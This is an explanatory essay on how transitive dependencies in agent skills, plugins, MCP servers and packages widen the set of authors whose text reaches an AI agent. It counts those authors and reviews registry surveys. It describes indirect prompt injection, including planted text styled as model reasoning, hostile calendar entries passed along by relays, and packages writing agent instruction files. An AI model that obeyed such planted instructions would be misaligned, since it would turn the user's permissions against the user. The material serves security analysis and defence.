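# How dependency chains extend the set of content sources an AI agent trusts

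## How other people's text reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, read and write files, and call services over the network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes its work as a loop in which the model takes in an observation, reasons about it, acts, and receives the result as its next observation. It matters whose text enters that loop, because an agent can delete a directory or send a file to a stranger.

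A model's context is everything it reads when it decides what to do next. This includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), project files loaded at the start of a session, tool descriptions, the results of earlier tool calls, and the model's own earlier reasoning. People other than the user write much of this text. Anyone who can write or change text that reaches the context is a source. A user chooses some sources directly by installing or opening an item (the root), but the root may depend on items by other authors, and those items may have dependencies of their own. An item that the root needs only because one of its dependencies needs it is a transitive dependency.

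### Why instructions and data run together

Conventional secure systems keep code and data apart by design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that in many applications built on language models, a user's command and a stranger's document are both natural language in the same context. Developers label the parts, which helps, but according to the survey the labels are not a hard security boundary.

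*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models represent those labels internally. A model receives one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments it works with, and special tags divide the stream into roles such as system, user and tool. The system prompt outranks the user, and tool output is supposed to inform the model without commanding it. To test whether models keep track of these roles, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifier to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. The tags made almost no difference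 to the scores, which depended almost entirely on the style of the writing. The gardening test used one open model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in several others, where text in the style of a user registered as user text despite its tool label.

Many planted instructions still fail. In the same paper, a standard one hidden in a web page worked in 0–2% of attempts against every model tested except one, where it worked in 26%. Success rose to 56–70% when the planted text imitated the style of the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist the standard versions mostly because they have seen similar ones in training, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar wording. Models newer than the GPT-5 generation they tested may do better, but users cannot rely on a model to recognize planted instructions if its success depends on how they are phrased. The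 maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, also say that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that someone else has put into a web page, an email or a calendar event.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. It is called "indirect" to distinguish it from a user typing hostile text into the conversation. Ye and colleagues cite work by Abdelnabi and colleagues for the version that reaches agents through their tools. That work dates from 2023, when agents of this sort were still new.

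### What people install

The oldest of the formats is the package, a bundle of reusable code. People install packages by name from public catalogues called registries. A Python developer who wants to read PDF files, for example, can get a library for it from the PyPI registry, and JavaScript has npm. Skills now have registries too, and Zhou and colleagues list one, SkillsMP, with more than 700,000 entries.

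A skill is a folder of guidance for a kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain an instruction file named SKILL.md and allows it to include scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill whose main file covers general handling of PDFs. A second file explains how to fill in forms, and a Python script extracts the form fields from a document.

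An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 specification, gives the example of a weather tool. The server advertises the tool with a name and a one-line description, the model calls it with the name of a city, and the server returns a few lines about temperature and cloud. Whoever runs the server controls both the description and the reply, and the model reads both. Servers can also supply resources, such as file contents, which the application attaches, and prompts, which the user chooses from a menu or by typing a command.

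Instruction files contain standing instructions for agents working on a project. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. The file might include a line such as "run `npm test` before committing". Several vendors' tools use AGENTS.md for the same purpose. Claude Code treats these files as context and does not enforce them, so the model can deviate from the instructions.

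A plugin bundles several components for distribution. According to Red Hat's August 2026 guide to securing Claude Code plugins, it can contain skills, scripts, saved prompts, MCP server configuration, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed moments such as the start of a session. One example in Anthropic's documentation is `deploy-kit`, an imaginary plugin that helps engineers deploy software.

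The formats look alike to someone installing them, but *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) sorts them by who decides when each takes effect. The software around the model always loads the instruction file, and it fires a hook whenever the matching event occurs. The model decides when to call an MCP tool. It usually also decides when to use a skill, by comparing the task with the skill's description, although a user can call a skill by name. A person installs the plugin, which may be the only one of these decisions a person makes.

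### Four kinds of link

Chains form because installed items refer to other things, and the references differ in how much anyone can know about them beforehand.

An author can declare the packages an item needs in a file that an installer can read. In Anthropic's *Constrain plugin dependency versions*, the plugin `deploy-kit` declares two others, one of which, `secrets-vault`, supplies credentials during a deployment. Claude Code installs both with `deploy-kit` and by default follows the latest version of each. Because the software can read these declarations, it can also block some dependencies. Claude Code won't automatically install a dependency from a different marketplace (its term for a plugin registry) unless the maintainer of the marketplace hosting the plugin at the start of the chain has allowed it.

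A sentence in a skill can direct the agent to use another skill, install a library, or read a web page. The skill format has no field for dependencies, only an optional "compatibility" line of up to 500 characters of free text, where an author might mention that the skill needs Docker and internet access. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recovers these links by searching a skill's metadata, instructions and scripts. A package name in a skill may be a requirement or just part of an example, so for weaker mentions the tool records a dependency only if the registry holds a package of exactly that name and the surrounding text supports treating it as a dependency. References to other skills are harder to resolve because people often copy and rename skills, so the tool accepts one only if it finds a matching repository or file path. An agent that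 reads "use skill X" in the middle of a task faces the same ambiguity and will probably resolve it less carefully than the tool does.

**Live services.** The item, usually a plugin that registers an MCP server, holds only an address, and the agent receives the text when it calls the service. The operator can change what the server returns without touching the plugin, so, as Red Hat points out, the change requires no commit to the plugin's repository and passes no review there. The protocol also lets the server change its list of tools over time. Jia and colleagues' tool records these services but does not try to follow them further. The dependency chain may well continue through the operator's own systems, but nothing in the skill would reveal it.

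Some services, which can be called relays, mainly pass on other people's words. A search tool returns passages from web pages, an issue tracker returns whatever its users have posted, and a mail tool returns messages that may themselves contain forwarded messages. An honest and competent operator of a relay can still deliver hostile text. The Model Context Protocol maintainers mention a demonstration in which such text, placed in the description of a calendar event, reached the agent through a calendar server in a session that also had a tool for running code. They advise treating anything that a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. Relays make it hard to count an agent's sources. One can at least try to name the maintainer of a declared package, but the sources behind a mail tool include everyone who knows the address.

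One item can have all four links. A plugin for sorting bug reports might declare a second plugin as a dependency, contain a skill whose instructions mention a Python library, register a hosted MCP server, and use that server to read what strangers have written in a public tracker.

### Progressive disclosure

Because context is limited, agents load skills in stages, an approach known as progressive disclosure. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, at roughly 100 tokens per skill. If the model matches a task to a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, which the Agent Skills specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It then loads referenced files only if the task requires them.

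When a user asks about a PDF, the model recognises that the description of Anthropic's PDF skill fits the request and opens SKILL.md, which mentions a separate file on forms. The model also opens that file if the request involves filling in a form, but not if the user only wants a summary.

Staged loading saves context, but it also means that installation does not settle which text will influence an agent. A patient person could remove some of this uncertainty by reading all the files in the skill's folder, which are on disk from the start. But a web page that the skill links to may change between installation and the first time an agent opens it, and Destefanis singles out skills that fetch external content for this reason. Whether the agent opens the page at all depends on the task and on the model's judgement, which can vary between runs. The specification's guidance is to keep file references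 one level deep, but this applies only to files within the skill and does not limit what an outside link can lead to.

A CLAUDE.md instruction file can import other files, which can import further files up to four hops away. Claude Code expands all of them into the context when it loads the file that imports them. However, it loads instruction files in subdirectories only when the agent works with a file there.

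### The text route and the code route

An author somewhere in the chain can influence an agent in two ways. On the text route, the model reads what the author wrote, such as the body of a skill, a tool description or a web page. On the code route, the author's program runs on the machine and produces text that the model reads, such as printed output, an error message or a file left in the project folder.

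The code route is easy to miss because the model may never see the program. Destefanis explains that when an agent runs a script from a skill, normally only the script's output enters the context, not its source. The PDF skill's form extractor works this way because loading the code would waste space, but the model then can't judge how the script produced the output. Ordinary packages can also put text into an agent's context this way, even if nobody wrote them with agents in mind. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a simulation by the company's security testers in which code from a package wrote an AGENTS.md file that a coding agent then treated as trusted context.

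A malicious package can do more harm through an agent than through its own code alone. The agent may hold permissions that the package's code lacks, and people may accept the agent's changes to a project as work they asked for. There is still a fair objection to treating this as a separate problem, because anyone whose code already runs on a machine can do harm there directly. NVIDIA's testers acknowledge that their scenario starts from that position.

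### What it means for an agent to trust a source

Here, an agent trusts a source to the extent that its software loads the source's text into the context, or runs the source's code, without asking the user for a further decision. Anyone can check this by reading the documentation or watching the program. What the model "believes" about a text would be a much less reliable basis for the definition, because the measurements by Ye and colleagues changed so much with writing style alone.

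Claude Code's handling of imports illustrates the definition, because whether the program trusts imported text or asks about it first depends on where the import appears, even if the text is identical. If a shared project's instruction file imports files from outside the working directory, Claude Code lists them and asks for approval the first time. If the import is in the user's personal instruction file, Claude Code loads it without asking in most sessions, on the grounds that the user wrote that file.

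Software can also admit text at a lower rank, for example by labeling a web page as tool output. This protects less than keeping the text out, because the model may not follow the label, so the decision to admit a source matters most. For MCP servers, that decision is usually made once. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most client programs treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions afterwards. Red Hat describes the same pattern in plugins, where the user agrees only to an installation, but a skill then invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts a server. In practice, that single agreement extends to the closure, meaning the root and everything reachable from it through dependencies and references.

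## Counting the authors in a dependency chain

If a single agreement lets in the whole closure, it helps to know how many people that includes. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) worked out a way to count them before today's agents existed. They drew npm as a directed graph, in which each point is a package and an arrow runs from it to every package it depends on. Following the arrows from one package leads to all the others that its users implicitly trust. The researchers then looked up who had publishing rights on each of those packages and merged the lists.

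The method carries over to agents if the graph has more kinds of point. Let the points be skills, plugins, packages, web pages and services, and draw an arrow from item *x* to item *y* if *x* needs *y* or refers the agent to it. Write C(r) for the closure of a root *r*, found by following the arrows, and A(x) for the people and organisations able to change item *x*. The set of sources is then

S(r) = ⋃ A(x), for every item *x* in C(r).

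The union sign ⋃ means that someone who maintains three of the items counts once. The union also works when chains meet or loop. Jia and colleagues found a loop somewhere in the dependency chains of about 30% of the skills that had dependencies, so their tool keeps a list of the skills it has visited and stops when it reaches one again.

A(x) is harder to determine than C(r). Zimmermann and colleagues count everyone with publishing rights and call the result a lower bound, because people who contribute code without those rights can also affect what gets published. Several people may also share one account, as they suspect several Microsoft developers do with `types`, one of the largest accounts on npm. Hosted services raise a similar problem, since the company that runs one has its own employees and suppliers. *Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks* (2020) deals with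 this by ending the graph at suppliers who take full responsibility for a component and cannot pass that responsibility on. A large company that runs an issue tracker may come close to meeting that condition, but people who write free skills rarely promise to take such responsibility.

### A worked count

Suppose someone installs a skill that writes release notes, which summarize the changes in a new version of a program. The skill and its dependencies are invented, but the links between them are ordinary.

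| Item | How the chain reaches it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Release-notes skill | The user installs it | 1 author |
| Changelog skill | The release-notes skill refers to it | 1 author |
| Documentation page | The release-notes skill refers to it | 1 author |
| Issue tracker | The release-notes skill refers to it | 1 operator, plus anyone who can post an issue |
| Package | The changelog skill needs it | 2 maintainers |
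| Three more packages | The first package needs them | 4 other maintainers |

That makes eight items and ten named parties, of whom the user chose one. The last three packages are three steps from the root.

If an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of compromising any given party, for example by stealing a password, and the ten chances are independent, then the probability that all ten parties get through the year safely is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%. The probability that at least one is compromised is therefore about 4.9%.

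The 0.5% is only an illustration. At 0.1% per party the total would be 1.0%, and at 2% it would be 18%. Whatever the figure, as long as it is small, ten parties carry nearly ten times the risk of one. In Zimmermann and colleagues' data from 2018, the average npm package relied on about 40 maintainers, which at 0.5% each would give 18%.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that compromising any one party is enough. In the 2020 model of IoT supply chains, this is an OR node. The model also has AND nodes, which fail only if everything feeding into them fails. If the package in the example accepted a release only after both maintainers approved it, an attacker would need both accounts. The total would fall from 4.9% to 3.9% with the same number of people.

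The assumption that parties are compromised independently is a more serious problem. It keeps the arithmetic simple, and *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) makes the same assumption about different types of attack on one company. But if all ten parties can only be compromised together, perhaps because they rely on the same login service, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is only 0.5%, though an attacker who succeeds controls the whole chain. If no two parties were ever compromised in the same year, the chance would be 5%, the maximum possible at 0.5% per party. The 4.9% estimate is already close to that maximum, and positive correlation would lower the chance of at least one compromise while making a large one more likely.

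That reasoning fails if one compromise raises everyone else's risk. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that researchers identified in November 2025, stole credentials and copied itself from package to package. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the security company Datadog's count of 796 compromised packages. During an outbreak like that, a figure such as 0.5% a year is a poor estimate of the risk to a maintainer whose colleague has just lost an account.

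Shared maintainers reduce the number of parties in a chain. If one of the four lower maintainers in the example also maintained the package above, there would be nine parties instead of ten, and the formula would give 4.4%. This user's risk would be slightly lower, but a single takeover would reach two items. The same account may also be in thousands of other people's chains. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, in April 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 together could reach over half of npm. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) cites a figure of up to 1 million packages for individual accounts.

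From the same graph, a user therefore wants to know how many parties one root trusts, while an attacker wants to know how many roots one party reaches. Zimmermann and colleagues use two graphs of six packages each to show that averages can't distinguish these two counts. In one graph, five packages all depend on the sixth, so a user of any of the five trusts one other package. In the other, a single package relies on three others. The average number of trusted packages is 5/6 in both.

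The formula also gives every party the same weight. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes how npm automatically runs any installation scripts in a package when a developer installs it, with the user's full privileges. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but someone who takes over a maintainer's account can add one to a package that people already use. A package three steps down the chain runs with the same rights as one the user picked. Someone who writes a documentation page can influence the agent only through text, and only if the agent opens the page and acts on it. It is hard to see how to weight the parties by potential damage, because the scale would have to cover both installation scripts and text.

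### Three different sets of sources

S(r) contains everyone who *could* influence the agent. In any one run, the agent reads text from only some of them, and only some of that text changes what it does. Claims about "trusted sources" are often confusing because these three sets have very different sizes.

In one run of the release-notes skill, the agent opens both skills, fetches four issues from the tracker, and writes the notes itself because the release is small. It doesn't open the documentation page or install the package. It has read text from three named parties and up to four strangers. For a larger release the next month, it installs the package and runs it to list the changes. All six package maintainers now belong in the set, because any of them could have altered the printed list.

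Computer scientists can track the second set with a method called information-flow control. A system attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as programs process the data. In *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels*, a label can be the set of parties who may have tainted a value, which is effectively a list of sources. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the idea to agents, using a running label that covers everything the agent has observed so far.

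Language models make such labels grow quickly. Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's output came from which parts of its input, so according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only available assumption is that the output carries all the input labels combined. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this rule, counts tool descriptions among the inputs, and acknowledges that the rule may be too conservative. Once an agent reads a public tracker, everything it writes for the rest of the session counts as partly the work of strangers, which is safe but soon makes the labels uninformative.

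The third set requires a counterfactual: would the agent have acted differently without this text? He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the context at step *t* as

H(t) = (the user's task, all earlier actions, all earlier observations).

The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on H(t). A source belongs to the third set if removing its text from H(t) would change that distribution. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes the direct test for this, called leave-one-out, which removes one passage and measures the effect on the model's output.

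Leave-one-out can miss the influence of sources that duplicate each other. If two issues report the same bug, removing only one may not change the agent's behaviour, although removing both would. Comparing whole runs is also unreliable, because small differences in planning build up. AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, avoids this build-up by replaying the original history up to the step in question and changing only how the outside text appears. It then checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call.

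A source in the third set hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. If an issue reports that the new version removes a feature, the agent may number the release 3.0 instead of 2.5, and the user would want it to. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool, whose reply has to influence the transfer, but the tool has no authority to choose a different recipient.

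Ahad and colleagues tested whether a leave-one-out score can distinguish attacks from legitimate use of tool results. In 24 constructed cases, they moved one necessary value, such as the account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and left the action unchanged. With both of the models used to calculate the score, it moved in the direction of an attack in all 24 cases. On average, it moved further than when they changed the action to one that the user hadn't authorised. The sample is small and they had to reconstruct the score from a published description, but one would expect a measure of influence to react to ordinary use of tools as well as to attacks, as this score did.

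Users can hand over more authority than this. He et al. give the example of a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit. Anyone who can edit the file can then get a task done by adding it to the list, without having to trick the model. They contrast this with a request to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's author can determine which of them gets the email but has no authority to make the agent email anyone else.

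Installing a skill is like the to-do list case, since the user wants the agent to follow what the author wrote. But in the example, the user chose only the release-notes skill. Its author chose the changelog skill, and that skill's author chose the package. It is unclear how much authority carries over at each step, and the graph doesn't show this, because an arrow records only that one item refers to another.

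### When the set changes or has no end

Each of these sets also needs a date. Zimmermann and colleagues define their graph at a specific time because npm packages usually accept a range of versions for each dependency, so the same package can bring in different code on different days. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* that a skill's full set of dependencies may not exist yet when the agent starts using the skill, since some are determined only when they are needed. They base a formal graph of skills and services on this observation. Live services can also change while their address stays the same, and according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the registry for MCP servers does not version tool definitions.

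Let S₀ be the set of sources on the day the user approved the root, and S₁ the set on the day the agent acts. The user had no chance to consider the people who are in S₁ but not in S₀. They can arrive without any new link in the chain. In the *event-stream* incident, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of an npm package to grant publishing rights and then removed the original maintainer. The package kept its name and its place in every dependency graph, but A(x) changed completely. The number of people who have access at some point during a year can be well above the number on any single day.

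The issue tracker is a different problem because nobody can list the people who might post on it, and a hostile stranger can post an issue without compromising anyone. The relevant chance is that someone posts hostile text and the agent then reads it. Putting a very large number into the formula would give a result approaching 100%, but it would misdescribe this danger.

The stranger stays in the set even when their text passes through the operator. *SPA* (2026), a design for controlling information flow in agents, treats the summary of an untrusted email as equally untrusted, so an attacker can't make text trusted by having a model rewrite it. Because S(r) is a union, one open item anywhere in the closure makes the root open too, with no finite list of authors. For example, a skill that never mentions a tracker is open if it refers to a skill that reads one.

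For a root like this, the first set can't be described much more precisely than "ten named parties plus anyone who can post." The second set is still finite, because the agent fetched four issues and the tracker shows who posted them. For planning, knowing whether posting is open to anyone with an account or only to project members is probably more useful than estimating how many people may post.

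### Thompson's compiler

The concern about unseen authors long predates agents. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made it famous in a 1983 lecture that was published the following August, according to *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004). In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described tampering with a C compiler, the program that translates C source code into a form that a machine can run.

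He began with a harmless example. To add a new symbol for the vertical tab character to a compiler, a programmer has to state the character's code number, 11, only once. After compiling once, the programmer can delete the number from the source, because the compiled program now supplies it. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version is compiled by an older one and can inherit behavior that appears nowhere in its own source.

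Thompson then made the compiler recognise Unix's login program and add a password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes. After compiling that version, he could delete both changes from the source. The next person to build the compiler from the clean source would still get a tampered one.

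The compiler belongs to the closure of every program it translates, although none of those programs lists it as a dependency. It also depends on its own predecessor, so its sources include people who could change a version that nobody uses any more. A count based on declared dependencies would miss all of these people.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out almost all software. He makes a more usable suggestion in the lecture's subtitle, that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. That requires knowing who they are. The analogy with agents is closer for code than for text, because Thompson's compiler inserted the password every time, whereas a planted sentence works on a model only some of the time. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier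 operating system.

### Hardy's confused deputy

The other classic case also involves a compiler, but nobody had tampered with this one. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

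The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy traces the fault to a program that "runs with authority stemming from two sources" and cannot specify which one it is using. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone else added a permission. Finding the error would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

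An agent is in a similar position, but with many more parties. It acts with the user's permissions on text from everyone in the second set, and experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that the labels meant to separate those parties inside the model are weak. An author three steps down the chain may have no access to the user's files, but if the agent follows that author's text, it uses the user's access.

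Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would have held one token for the statistics file, and each user would have passed it another for the debugging output. It would have had no token for the billing file, whatever name the user typed.

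In the example, an agent running the changelog skill might hold only a token for the changelog file. There would still be ten named parties and an unknown number of strangers, but each could do much less through the agent. Such a limit is harder to arrange than it was for a compiler, because people use agents partly to choose files and recipients that nobody named in advance.

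## What registry surveys show about the length of the chains

The release-notes skill and its ten named parties are imaginary, so they can't show how long real chains are. Researchers measure that by applying the same method to a whole registry, as they have done with packages for years. Jia and colleagues know of no such survey of skills before their own in 2026, mainly because no tool could find the links.

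### Package registries

npm publishes the dependencies that each release declares, so Zimmermann and colleagues could build their graph without installing any of its 676,539 packages. In 2018, when their data ends, the average package declared 2.8 dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011. Counting the whole chain raised that to about 80 packages, with the 40 or so maintainers mentioned earlier behind them. The number of maintainers had almost doubled in three years.

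Individual packages vary widely around these averages. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers on average, half the figure for npm as a whole. Only around 30% of them relied on more than ten, but 643 relied on more than a hundred. Someone who installs a popular package may therefore be trusting a few people or more than a hundred.

The figure of 80 is also less exact than it looks. Trust and reach count the same dependencies from opposite ends, so their averages on any one graph must be equal, but Zimmermann and colleagues report an average of about 80 for trust and about 230 for reach. They may have averaged over different sets of packages.

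Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, compared ten package ecosystems, using 50 popular projects from each. The measure is the amplification factor, which is the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones (or by one, if a project declares none). These are the results for five of the ten:

| Ecosystem | Mean direct | Mean transitive | Mean factor | Median factor |
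|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 24.70 | 4.00 |
| Go Modules | 7.7 | 27.3 | 4.48 | 1.67 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Arafat concludes that Maven deserves more attention than npm, which has the worse reputation. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Maven, because Arafat counted different kinds of dependencies in the two registries. For Maven, Arafat counted only what a project needs to compile and run. For npm, Arafat also counted development dependencies, the tools that a package's own developers use. Zimmermann and colleagues left these out of their main measurements because npm doesn't install them for people who only use the package. Development tools help explain why the npm projects average 30.9 direct dependencies, and having more direct dependencies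 lowers the factor. Dividing Zimmermann and colleagues' two averages, 80 and 2.8, gives a factor of about 29 for npm, close to Maven's, although a ratio of averages can differ from an average of ratios.

Maven's mean also owes a lot to a few projects. With a sample of 50, its 95% confidence interval runs from 11.8 to 40.9.

The total number of packages matters more than the factor when counting authors. The npm and Maven projects bring in about the same number on average, 84 for npm and 80 for Maven. A higher factor means that a person who reads only the project's own list would miss a larger share of the chain.

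### Finding links in prose

SkillDepAnalyzer, which Jia and colleagues built to recover links from a skill's text, first separates the front matter (the block of named fields at the top) from the rest and collects everything that might be a dependency. It then assesses each candidate in context, accepting an installation command immediately but a bare mention only if it passes the checks described earlier. It keeps candidates that fail as notes but leaves them out of the graph.

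The analyser sorts the rest into packages, skills and services, and follows only the packages and skills. For a package, it looks up further dependencies on the local machine, then in the registry if that fails. For a skill, it searches for the best match by name, repository, path, owner and number of GitHub stars, in that order of priority, and analyses the match in the same way.

The output is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of an item's components and how they relate. Such lists are common for ordinary software, but existing standards do not treat a skill as a distinct component. Jia and colleagues designed SkillBOM, a format that does and that can exchange data with the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX.

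To test the analyser, two researchers read 500 skills and listed the dependencies by hand. One found 1,583 and the other 1,590, and they agreed on 1,581, so the definition of a dependency seems clear enough for careful people to apply. After discussing the rest, they settled on a list of 1,586. The analyser found 98% of the dependencies on that list (its recall), and 92% of those it reported were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.95. The best of five existing bill-of-materials generators scored 0.58 on packages alone, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, a language model instructed to do the same job, scored 0.52 overall.

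A second test used 100 skills with chains three to five levels deep. The analyser again scored 0.95, and its precision was 98%, which suggests that errors did not build up much from one level to the next.

Neither test shows how accurate the analyser is on a whole registry. Jia and colleagues chose the 500 skills to cover each kind of dependency well, and these skills had more than three dependencies each. In the registry, the analyser found no dependencies in most skills. False alarms make up a larger share of a tool's reports when real cases are rarer, so the analyser's precision on the registry is probably below 92%. Only two of the 100 deeper chains reached five levels, which provides little evidence of its accuracy on the very large graphs that the survey found.

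### What skills depend on

On June 6, 2026, SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills, more than twice the figure Zhou and colleagues gave. Jia and colleagues downloaded 1,434,046 of them. Because SkillsMP indexes every public skill file on GitHub, its count reflects the skills people have written more than the skills people use.

Nearly all of the skills have a name and a description, but only 20.12% include a version, and only 1.40% have a field that could declare a dependency, such as `requires`. Yet the analyser found a direct dependency in 36.60% of the skills, so at least 96% of those have no field for declaring it.

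Services are the most common kind of dependency. The analyser found that 22.25% of skills use one directly, while 15.48% need a package and 8.92% refer to another skill. It doesn't trace what services depend on, so a measured chain ends when it reaches one. The analyser found no dependencies in the other 63.40% of skills. Users of those skills trust the author and whoever wrote anything the agent fetches on its own.

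Most skills contain little code. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,497 software-engineering skills by their main form and found that 63.8% consisted of instructions alone and 13.6% came with scripts, libraries or applications. Skills for other kinds of work may well have even less code. So skill authors mostly reach an agent through text, and packages often get in because the agent follows written instructions to install them.

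Some skills depend on tools or other skills that nobody has defined. SkillNet, one of the marketplaces that Cao and colleagues searched, had rated 0.5% of its software-engineering skills as poor on whether an agent could run them, in some cases for this reason. An agent that meets such a reference has to guess, and a stranger could later publish something under the missing name.

Even when the name exists, it may not identify a single skill. In Jia and colleagues' data, 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other. Of the shared names, 99.31% belong to files with different contents, and 88.76% occur in more than one repository. If an author writes "use the code-review skill", there may be many candidates by different people. An arrow in the survey's graph can therefore correctly show that a skill has a dependency but point to a skill by the wrong author.

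### How far the chains run

For the median skill with dependencies, the amplification factor is 0.5, or one transitive dependency for every two direct ones. It rises to 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th, with a maximum of 979, so a typical chain is short but a few are very long. Arafat's npm projects had a higher median, 0.96, but their largest factor was 76.2, well below the 99th percentile for skills. However, a sample of 50 popular projects provides little evidence about the top 1% of a registry, so it's hard to say whether skills have a longer tail than packages.

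One extreme case is a skill called `windows-95-web-designer`. It declares no packages and refers to just three other skills, but its complete dependency graph holds 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages. Jia and colleagues inspected this and other extreme cases by hand and found that such skills often act as coordinators, leaving the work to a few other skills that each bring in their own dependencies.

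The survey also gives 1,754 as its highest amplification factor for packages. This skill declares no packages, so the figure appears to be the package count divided by one, as in Arafat's formula. It doesn't mean that a single declared package brought in 1,754 others.

Packages inherited from other skills are common across the registry. Rimraf, an npm package for deleting folders, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it. Skills inherit 71.87% of their npm exposures and 73.33% of their PyPI exposures from other skills. An exposure seems to mean one package that one skill can reach, in which case a skill with 1,754 packages counts 1,754 times. Many of the packages counted belong to a few very large chains, and the share of skills that inherit packages is much smaller than these percentages.

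Jia and colleagues report that 22.42% of "dependency-bearing" skills gain packages only through other skills, but it is unclear which skills that term covers. If it covers all 524,802 skills with a dependency of some kind, 22.42% is about 118,000 skills. If it covers only the 127,891 that refer to another skill, 22.42% is about 29,000. The paper also reports that 30.41% of root skills with dependencies have a loop in their chains. This can't be a percentage of all 524,802, because it would come to about 160,000 skills, more than the number that refer to another skill, and a loop among skills requires such a reference. If the base is the 127,891 skills, about 39,000 involve a loop, which is under 3% of the registry.

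### Clusters and concentration

A loop forms when skills refer to one another, directly or through other skills. Jia and colleagues call a group of skills a dependency cluster if every member leads to every other. In one example, a skill for Microsoft's Defender security product relies on a second skill for the general design of detection rules. The second skill has mutual links with two more, one for Microsoft Sentinel and one for threat hunting. The members of a cluster typically cover different parts of the same job. A user who picks any one of them depends on the whole cluster, so reviewing one skill on its own makes little sense.

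The largest cluster Jia and colleagues describe has 140 skills about holding Bitcoin securely, all from a single repository, `claude-dev-suite`, and possibly from a single author. The survey doesn't show how many people a user trusts, because it counts items rather than the people who can change them. It has no equivalent of npm's 40 maintainers per package, so a chain of 140 skills could add one author or 140. For `windows-95-web-designer`, the packages alone probably add several hundred maintainers, if the ratio is similar to npm's in 2018.

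Links also concentrate on a few popular targets. Jia and colleagues measured this with a normalized Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item receives the same number of links and 1 if a single item receives them all. The coefficient was 0.925 for links between skills and 0.944 for links to packages, compared with 0.87 for npm in an earlier study. Most skills probably receive no links at all, which would explain why the coefficient for links between skills is so high even though the 20 most popular skills receive only 14.12% of them.

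The concentration of influence that helps attackers also makes defence easier. In a simulation on the 2018 npm data, Zimmermann and colleagues found that vetting about 140 of the most influential maintainers would halve the average number of unvetted maintainers that a package relies on.

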